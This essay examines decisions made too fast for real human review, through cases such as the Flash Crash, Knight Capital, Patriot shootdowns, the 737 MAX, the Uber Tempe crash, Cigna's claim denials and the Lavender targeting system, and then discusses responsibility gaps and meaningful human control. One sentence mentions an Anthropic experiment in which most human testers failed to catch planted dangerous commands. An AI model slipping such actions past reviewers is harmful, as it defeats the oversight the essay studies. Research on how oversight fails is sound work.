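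### Cheaper trading and better prices

The race for speed is a side effect of the move to electronic trading, which helped investors. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, early research found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes reflect new information better. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading clearly reduced costs. But most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and as late as about 2011 firms still commonly measured the race in thousandths of a second. The later move to millionths therefore can't account for most of the savings. The extra speed may still have been useful, since costs that have already fallen a long way have less room to fall further.

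In theory, making exchanges even faster could widen or narrow the spread. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* summarises a model by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican in which a faster exchange lets dealers correct stale prices sooner, but also makes an ordinary investor's order less likely to reach a stale offer before a rival's does. The spread widens only if news arrives often compared with ordinary orders.

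*Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) uses 24 days on which market information became more timely for a fast group before a slow one. The estimated effect on the spread was almost exactly zero. But the two groups' spreads were already moving differently before the change (p = 0.004), so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timelier information.

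### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and securities trading, investigated together, and their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. According to press accounts of the findings, a fund manager had set a program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, on a day when markets were already unsettled. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

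That rule works badly when volume rises without any new demand. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume doubles, it sells 18,000. Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, absorbed the program's sales for about nine minutes. Over the next three minutes they sold heavily, and the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves.

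FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Among investors with longer-term reasons to trade, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and when trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise. The program kept selling until 2:51 without stopping the recovery, so the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much as the program.

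The pause plausibly helped by giving buy orders time to collect and trading programs time to adjust, since nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. Prices may also have reversed without the pause, and this was a single event with nothing to compare it to. The pause applied only to the futures, while a second crisis, in individual shares, was beginning at about the same time.

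In a survey that June, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed the crash mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's audit trail, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded as they had on the three previous days. They could still have made it worse by holding few contracts and passing them on quickly. This does little harm on a quiet day, but on 6 May it raised the volume that the selling program was following.

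### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In the preceding days, a technician had installed new order-routing software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When Power Peg was in use, a counter had stopped it once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the program. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed.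 Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

From about 8:01, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who got them generally didn't read them. Staff had about an hour and a half to fix the mistake before it did any harm, but they didn't act in that time.

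Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight could see a large position building up in one account. The account collected positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where these came from. The staff's monitoring screen had no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. It also didn't show the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know it already. Nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about one second.

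Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the cause while the router went on trading. During the search, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. They could have disconnected the router without first understanding the fault. Wiener describes a similar case, in which an operator has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it, though Knight could have settled that question in advance with a written rule.

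### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some exchanges have tried to reduce the advantage of speed by adding a short delay, or "speed bump", to incoming orders. If the delay holds up all ten messages in the £40 race equally, the fastest still arrives first. To protect the dealer, the exchange has to delay the orders to buy for longer than the dealer's cancellation. An ordinary investor may then try to accept an offer and find that it has gone. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes another version, which slows fast connections to match the slowest participant. This is fair, but everyone has to wait for the most distant trader. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bump proposals between 2015 and 2019, and find no broad agreement on what regulators should do about fast trading.

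Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example, the dealer's cancellation would count even if it arrived last, as long as it was in the same batch. If it missed the batch, the nine rivals would have to compete on price and would bid up towards £10.05, so the dealer would get roughly what the shares were worth. A lead of ten microseconds would matter only if the news broke right at the end of a batch, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

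A delay long enough to stop traders racing each other can be far too short to make a crash less severe. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan took orders from a continuous market and matched them again in batches. Auctions held once a second left trades and prices nearly unchanged, while auctions held once a minute made crashes significantly less severe. Budish and colleagues made a stronger case for very short batches in a letter to the CFTC, arguing that batching would attract more orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because Jagannathan kept the orders fixed, whereas traders would probably place different orders under new rules.

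In a model by Eibelshaeuser and Smetak, batch auctions let dealers charge more than their costs even under perfect competition, although a small change to the design removes the problem. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a result that the best interval between auctions is a few seconds for a typical large American share. Jagannathan notes that batch auctions haven't caught on and calls for market experiments to find out why. One explanation is that exchanges sell faster access and would lose some of that revenue if speed stopped mattering.

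### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

A circuit breaker halts trading when some measure, usually a price change, crosses a threshold. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Breakers catch only the problems someone specified in advance, so Sandberg objects that they may create a false sense of security about other problems. To work well, a breaker would have to halt trading in every dangerous situation without halting it in harmless ones.

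The events of 6 May partly support his objection. America's market-wide circuit breakers never tripped, according to an SEC passage quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, but the one in Chicago did. The objection therefore applies more to particular triggers than to breakers in general. The pause also needs to be long enough. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

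Knight's controls fit Sandberg's description even better. One of them set a 9.5% limit on how far an order's price could differ from the market price. But Power Peg's error was sending too many orders, and the limit didn't apply to those 212 customer orders anyway because they had come in before the market opened. In October 2011, Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems might send mistaken orders for different reasons.

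A limit on the firm's total exposure, checked before each order goes out, can stop faulty trading whatever the cause, because orders triggered by an old program or by leftover test data both use up capital. Such a limit is a simple action envelope, a range of actions that an accountable person approves in advance. Harm can still occur below the limit, and a limit set too low will block good trades.

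The rule requiring these limits was already in force when Knight failed, and the company's own review had concluded that it complied. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. The case is good evidence that a connected limit would have reduced the losses, and that a firm may lack one even when the law requires it. The SEC settled for a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost from the mistake, so it probably gave the firm little additional reason to be careful.

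### From trades to decisions about people

The race for speed in trading extends to other decisions only where being first is rewarded. Ana's bank doesn't lose a customer's transfer to a rival because she takes four minutes to make a phone call. Two lenders competing for the same borrower may be closer to the traders' position, where a firm that slows down alone loses business and only a rule for all firms would help. Even then, a delay of a tenth of a second would only make the competition between machines fairer, and a delay meant to make a person think would have to be much longer.

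Pausing is also easier in a market than in a benefits system. When E-Mini trading stopped for five seconds, most traders lost very little. A pause in benefit payments leaves a family without money, so a circuit breaker for welfare decisions would need a rule about who gets paid in the meantime.

Average costs are more misleading for decisions about people than for trades. A cost of half a basis point on each of millions of trades is a small charge on everyone. An automated system that wrongly refuses one application in a thousand could have an equally small average cost, but all of it would fall on a few families. Those errors are also harder to find, because researchers can check a trade against the price one second later but have no similar figure to show that a refused applicant was eligible.

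The lessons from Knight apply best outside finance because few of them depend on prices or competition. A welfare office could also have warnings that nobody reads, a screen that shows a total but not the limit, and staff who don't know whether they may switch the system off. It could cap the number of refusals its software may issue in an hour without a person's approval, as Knight could have capped its exposure. The right cap would be harder to choose, since a sudden rise in refusals might come from a fault or from a change in who is applying.

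## Investigations of decisions made in seconds

The SEC could reconstruct Knight's 45 minutes of trading because computers had recorded every order. It is harder to find out what a person saw, considered and overlooked in a few seconds, and the evidence on the best-known cases varies in strength. Official bodies examined the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Most of what the public knows about Cigna's claim denials and Israel's Lavender targeting system comes from journalists who relied on internal documents and unnamed insiders. Cigna and the Israeli military dispute parts of those accounts.

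### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies approaching objects so that its missiles can shoot down threats. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, as Fox News reported. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its classified report on the system's performance.

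The software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the crews had been trained to trust the software. The summary doesn't include either crew's decision time or describe their screens. The crews could presumably have held fire, but if the software had been right, a missile might have hit the battery or the troops it was protecting.

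The crews also had little to check the classification against. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries got little information from other radars, and some had a weak link even to their own battalion headquarters.

The Board thought that a largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy fired 1,000 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false at the same error rate. Crews who had learned to trust the software during a heavy attack would trust it far too much when missiles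 were few.

Fast, automatic operation also had successes. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Board did not blame any individual operator. It wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and it listed failures in identification, communication and the operating protocol. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to match. SpaceNews summarised the finding as the machine having too much autonomy. That seems fair, but more control would have helped only if the crews had also had better information. Without a working link to anyone else, they might have spent an extra minute looking at the same wrong label.

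### The 737 MAX and "immediate" action

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

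In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported that Boeing had followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that allowed it to assume "immediate action" by the pilot to relieve unexpected forces on the controls. Partly for this reason, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Because a lower rating meant less demanding safety requirements for the design, the assumption that pilots would react quickly reduced their protection if they did not.

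Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. On the accident flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, with no indication of which to deal with first, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator.

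Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it would push the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. They could also turn off the electric trim motor with two cutout switches and adjust the tail by hand. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each push until the last few. They had minutes in total but only seconds between corrections, which must have made it hard to work out the cause.

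The Ethiopian captain began to respond about three seconds after MCAS's first push ended, but he only partly reversed it. The crew soon discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The flight data show brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS pushed again five seconds later. This crew reacted fairly quickly and found the relevant procedure, so slow recognition can't explain the whole accident.

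A different Lion Air crew had faced the same sensor fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again for the rest of the flight. This let him test his diagnosis before relying on it. His success shows that pilots could survive the fault, but not how many crews would have.

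The NTSB did not assess the accident pilots' actions in its report, leaving that to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. American prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. They charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

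### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles an hour killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel of the modified Volvo to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

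| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
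| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The system had detected the woman in good time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the operators' training covered them.

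Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no warning that she needed to. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

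Removing the much-discussed delay might not have saved the woman, because Uber's software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. The system had lost much more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it was tracking her but did not predict a collision.

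Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system running and removed the delay. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also claimed its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

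The operator could have braked or steered at any time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That estimate may be low, because the car was still 243 feet away when it came out of the last curve, and it needed about 70 feet to stop at the braking force that police measured. Investigators at the scene found that the street lighting was good enough for a driver to see someone crossing.

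The operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity. She had enough time to decide, but she was not watching for most of it, and the alert left her only a fifth of a second to respond.

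Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Staff rarely reviewed the camera footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the operator's. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails, so a long run of uneventful trips increased the risk of inattention.

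The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. The board establishes causes and recommends improvements but does not assign fault or legal liability.

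Only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Watching television while supervising a test car was a serious failure, but Uber had decided to run the car with a single operator, no alert and automatic emergency braking disabled.

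### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters, who had seen internal documents and interviewed former employees, described a system called PXDX, which checks each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If the two do not match, the system sends the claim to a company doctor for denial.

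According to the former employees, the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patients' files. One recalled signing 50 in ten seconds. Each denial needed a doctor's signature, so there was formally a human in the loop, but without the files the doctors could not use their medical judgement.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Five minutes on each file would have taken her roughly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. She could deny this many only because the company did not expect her to read the files, and no deadline on an individual claim forced her to hurry.

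Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company had the right to refuse. Processing a medical denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the treatments, so Cigna had often paid low-value claims without looking at them. Muney said the list also discouraged unnecessary or even harmful care.

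The realistic alternative to instant denial may therefore have been instant payment. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. In an internal presentation, the company said it was paying for all such tests without review, and estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. Neither policy involved much deliberation, but the new one shifted the cost of errors from Cigna, which had been paying for unnecessary tests, to patients, some of whom would have to pay for necessary tests unless they appealed. In another internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

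Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer examined his medical record, found that the test had been medically necessary, and reversed the denial. Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor does not seem to have reviewed the claim as part of a batch, but still reached the same wrong decision.

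Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the PXDX system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two former executives disputed parts of its account. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and Ron Howrigon said that Cigna had been paying them before the system existed.

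Two members of Cigna health plans then sued the company in federal court in California, claiming that it had broken a state requirement for thorough, fair and objective review, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025, the court dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had done what they alleged.

### Lavender's 20 seconds

The most serious allegations of mass sign-off come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'*, based on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham (2024) reported that the army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants whom it could bomb. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people, according to Utrecht University's summary of the testimony.

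Early in the war, the army reportedly gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had selected someone. One officer told Abraham that he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, which was enough to confirm that the person was male (Longreads, 2024). Another, whom Abraham calls B., spoke of "just a few seconds", as Common Dreams also reported.

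At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks, so a shortage of time can't fully explain such brief checks. Abraham's sources described pressure from above for more targets, which would be throughput pressure, but they also said the army had decided that very little checking was necessary.

According to Abraham, it made that decision after staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90% as linked to militant groups. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. The check on the person's sex would have caught some of these errors, since the groups' fighters were men. But even if staff had spent an hour on it, that check could not have caught, for example, a man with the same name as a militant. A useful check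 would have needed different information as well as more time.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI, but said that the output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the *Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify militants and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers under pressure could have done much less than those rules required. The officers' accounts are damaging partly because the officers describe their own conduct, but readers can't check who they are or how typical their experience was. Abraham's sources mainly blamed the policy, and officers uneasy about their own part in it would have some reason to blame it. No public investigation has established how long approvals usually took, or how many of the people killed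 were on the list by mistake.

### Whether faster analysis gives commanders more time

Armies want speed beyond this one system. In the 2026 *Financial Times* column republished by The Straits Times, the writer describes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, shrinking from hours to minutes or seconds. She warns that even when people make the final decision, the systems can hugely increase the number of potential targets they are shown. Her claim about time is plausible, but the column is an opinion piece without measurements from a particular operation, so it doesn't establish how long commanders now spend on each strike.

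Supporters of these systems can reply that faster analysis gives commanders more time to think. Suppose a commander has an hour to decide whether to strike a vehicle before it reaches a town. If analysts need 50 minutes to identify it, she has 10 minutes left to decide, but if software identifies it in 5, she has 55. She can use the extra time to ask for another drone pass, consult a lawyer or wait to see who gets out.

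That works if she still has only one vehicle to consider. If the software identifies ten vehicles in the same five minutes and her superiors expect a decision on all of them within the hour, she has five and a half minutes for each, less than she had without the software. With five vehicles she would have 11 minutes for each, slightly more than before. Whether faster analysis gives her more time for each decision therefore depends on how many decisions it adds. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army used much of the time it saved to approve more targets.

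The claim is most convincing when the enemy sets the deadline. A Patriot crew cannot delay an incoming missile, so it benefits from earlier and more accurate tracking. An army working through a list of suspects can more often wait, though waiting can also do harm if a suspect is preparing an attack or about to move into a crowded building.

### Quick decisions that ended well

Investigators usually study quick decisions after something has gone wrong. Nobody opens an inquiry when an operator sees a pedestrian and brakes in time, so case reports can't show how often short reviews end well. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that figure doesn't show how many trips had required an operator to step in within seconds, or how many of those operators had succeeded. The figures for the Patriot come closest to a success rate, with nine engagements of enemy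 missiles and two of friendly aircraft, but they leave out every friendly aircraft that a crew correctly decided to spare.

Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials, but that total doesn't show how many were wrong. If 5% of the patients appealed, as the company expected, about 15,000 denials would get a second review. Patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases or be more persistent than the rest, so even the results of all those appeals would be a poor guide to the other 285,000 denials.

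The evidence on whether more time would have changed the result is strongest for Tempe, where investigators could calculate stopping distances and test other braking systems. For the 737 MAX, the earlier Lion Air crew's recovery is a useful comparison, but that crew differed from the others in more than the time they had. The Patriot summary does not allow even a rough estimate. All of these cases look simpler in hindsight, because investigators know which of many signals mattered.

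Mass sign-off would be easier to test. Cigna could have independent doctors read the full files for a random 1,000 denials. If they reversed ten, a 1.2-second review might be defensible for small claims, but 300 reversals would make it very hard to defend. The Israeli army reportedly checked a sample in a similar way, but this measured how often Lavender was right, not how many of its mistakes an officer could catch in 20 seconds.

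## Responsibility and law when review time is short

Checking a random sample of Cigna's denials would show how many were wrong, but not who is responsible for the wrong ones. It might be the doctors who signed them, the executives who designed the system, or nobody. Philosophers mostly ask who had enough control over the outcome. Lawmakers have mostly required that a person take part in the decision, which helps little if that person has only seconds to review it.

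### Knowledge and control

People usually count as responsible for what they do only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) specifies that they must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have a suitable set of alternatives.

A thirty-second veto window weakens both conditions for Ana. She sees the amount and the payee, but not that the customer has just moved house and is paying a new landlord. She can't call the customer; she can only release the money or let the cancellation stand. If the payment was legitimate, she can truthfully say that she didn't know and couldn't have found out in time.

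A short review window doesn't always excuse Ana. If the screen showed that the customer had paid the same landlord every month for three years, five seconds were enough. The hold button she forgot is a harder case. She could have used it at any time, and ignorance is a weak excuse when a person could easily have known better. But her responsibility depends largely on whether the bank trained her to use the button, and on whether anyone could be expected to remember it at the three-hundredth transfer of the day.

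A reviewer under pressure to clear 6,000 cases a day could have read the whole file for any one of them, but not for all of them. An investigator who looks at one bad decision in isolation will therefore tend to overestimate how much control she had, because she could have caught that mistake but couldn't have caught every one.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. A signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician sees a hole 20 minutes late, and the command to avoid it takes another 20. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible if the vehicle falls in during a sandstorm. Society shares such losses, for example through taxes and insurance.

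Matthias then gives the Mars vehicle software that learns from the ground it has crossed. If the vehicle drives into a hole by itself, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the machine learned the faulty behaviour on Mars. Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. This division no longer works when the machine keeps changing its own behaviour. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to blame anyone because nobody had enough control.

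His argument depends mainly on learning, but speed also plays a part. Some machines, he says, process too many variables too quickly for people to supervise them, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert confirm every result, because he argues that nobody would need the machine if an expert could always accompany it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist.

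The weakest step in Matthias's argument is his claim that society can't do without such systems. That may be true of exploring Mars, but a bank has options between a thirty-second review window and no fraud detection, such as holding suspicious payments for an hour. The technician's delay comes from the distance to Mars, whereas somebody may simply have chosen Ana's deadline. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers. By the same reasoning, a manager who runs a machine too fast for anyone to supervise may be responsible for that choice, which she probably had plenty of time to consider.

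### Tracking and tracing

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. The best-known philosophical account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), proposes two necessary conditions.

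The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there were children at a military target, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour. Good results alone don't prove that a system does this. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

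An investigator can test how well a human check tracks the facts that ought to matter by changing one of them and seeing whether the outcome changes. In the diffusion model, Ana caught almost none of the detector's errors when silence counted as agreement, so her review hardly affected the outcome for wrongly flagged transfers. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands was in effect a tracking test, and most of its testers failed it.

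Under the tracing condition, at least one person among those who design, deploy or operate the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like a drunk driver who can't control his car when he crashes. His responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing he would be driving.

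Aircraft software that steers planes away from each other shows how tracing works at high speed. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it, for instance if the other pilot is obviously ignoring it. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a duty to check the system, or have others check it, before relying on it. Responsibility for a collision may trace back to a pilot's failure to check when they could have, or to an engineer or inspector who let the pilot down. Designers therefore also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

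On this account, people can control a fast machine without approving each of its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander might control an autonomous weapon by deciding carefully where and when to use it, although they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. An action envelope works the same way. Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control, and is culpable for that reason.

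### The moral crumple zone

Somebody may be blamed for a failure even when nobody had enough control to deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of a complex system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator has limited control but takes most of the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

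One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Faced with many alarms and believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

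Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, so haste was not their only problem. They mostly lacked correct information, and the bad information they had would have misled them at a slower pace too.

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that this kind of blame occurs but not how often. She opens with the Tempe crash, which fits her concept only partly. The operator was the only one charged, but she had been watching her phone instead of the road. A reviewer who signs hundreds of denials without access to the files is a clearer example, because that person is named as responsible for decisions they have almost no control over.

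### Responsibility for setting the pace

A natural reply to the responsibility gap is that responsibility shifts to whoever set the review window, staffing or quota. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophical example in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have them all shot if he refuses. Responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. Similarly, a manager who gives one reviewer 6,000 cases a day can work out, without understanding neural networks, that this leaves 4.8 seconds for each. She can also hire more people or send fewer cases. She therefore meets the conditions of knowledge and control better than the reviewer does.

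This reply is strong when one person or group knowingly decided how little checking was enough, as insiders' accounts suggest happened with Cigna and Lavender, but weaker when the pace results from several people's separate decisions. Suppose a bank's software team makes its detector more sensitive, so that it flags 6,000 transfers a day instead of 600. The head of staffing, who has heard only that the detector has improved, freezes hiring. A compliance officer then requires a human signature on every flagged transfer. Each decision looks defensible given what that person knew, but together they leave the reviewer with 4.8 seconds per case.

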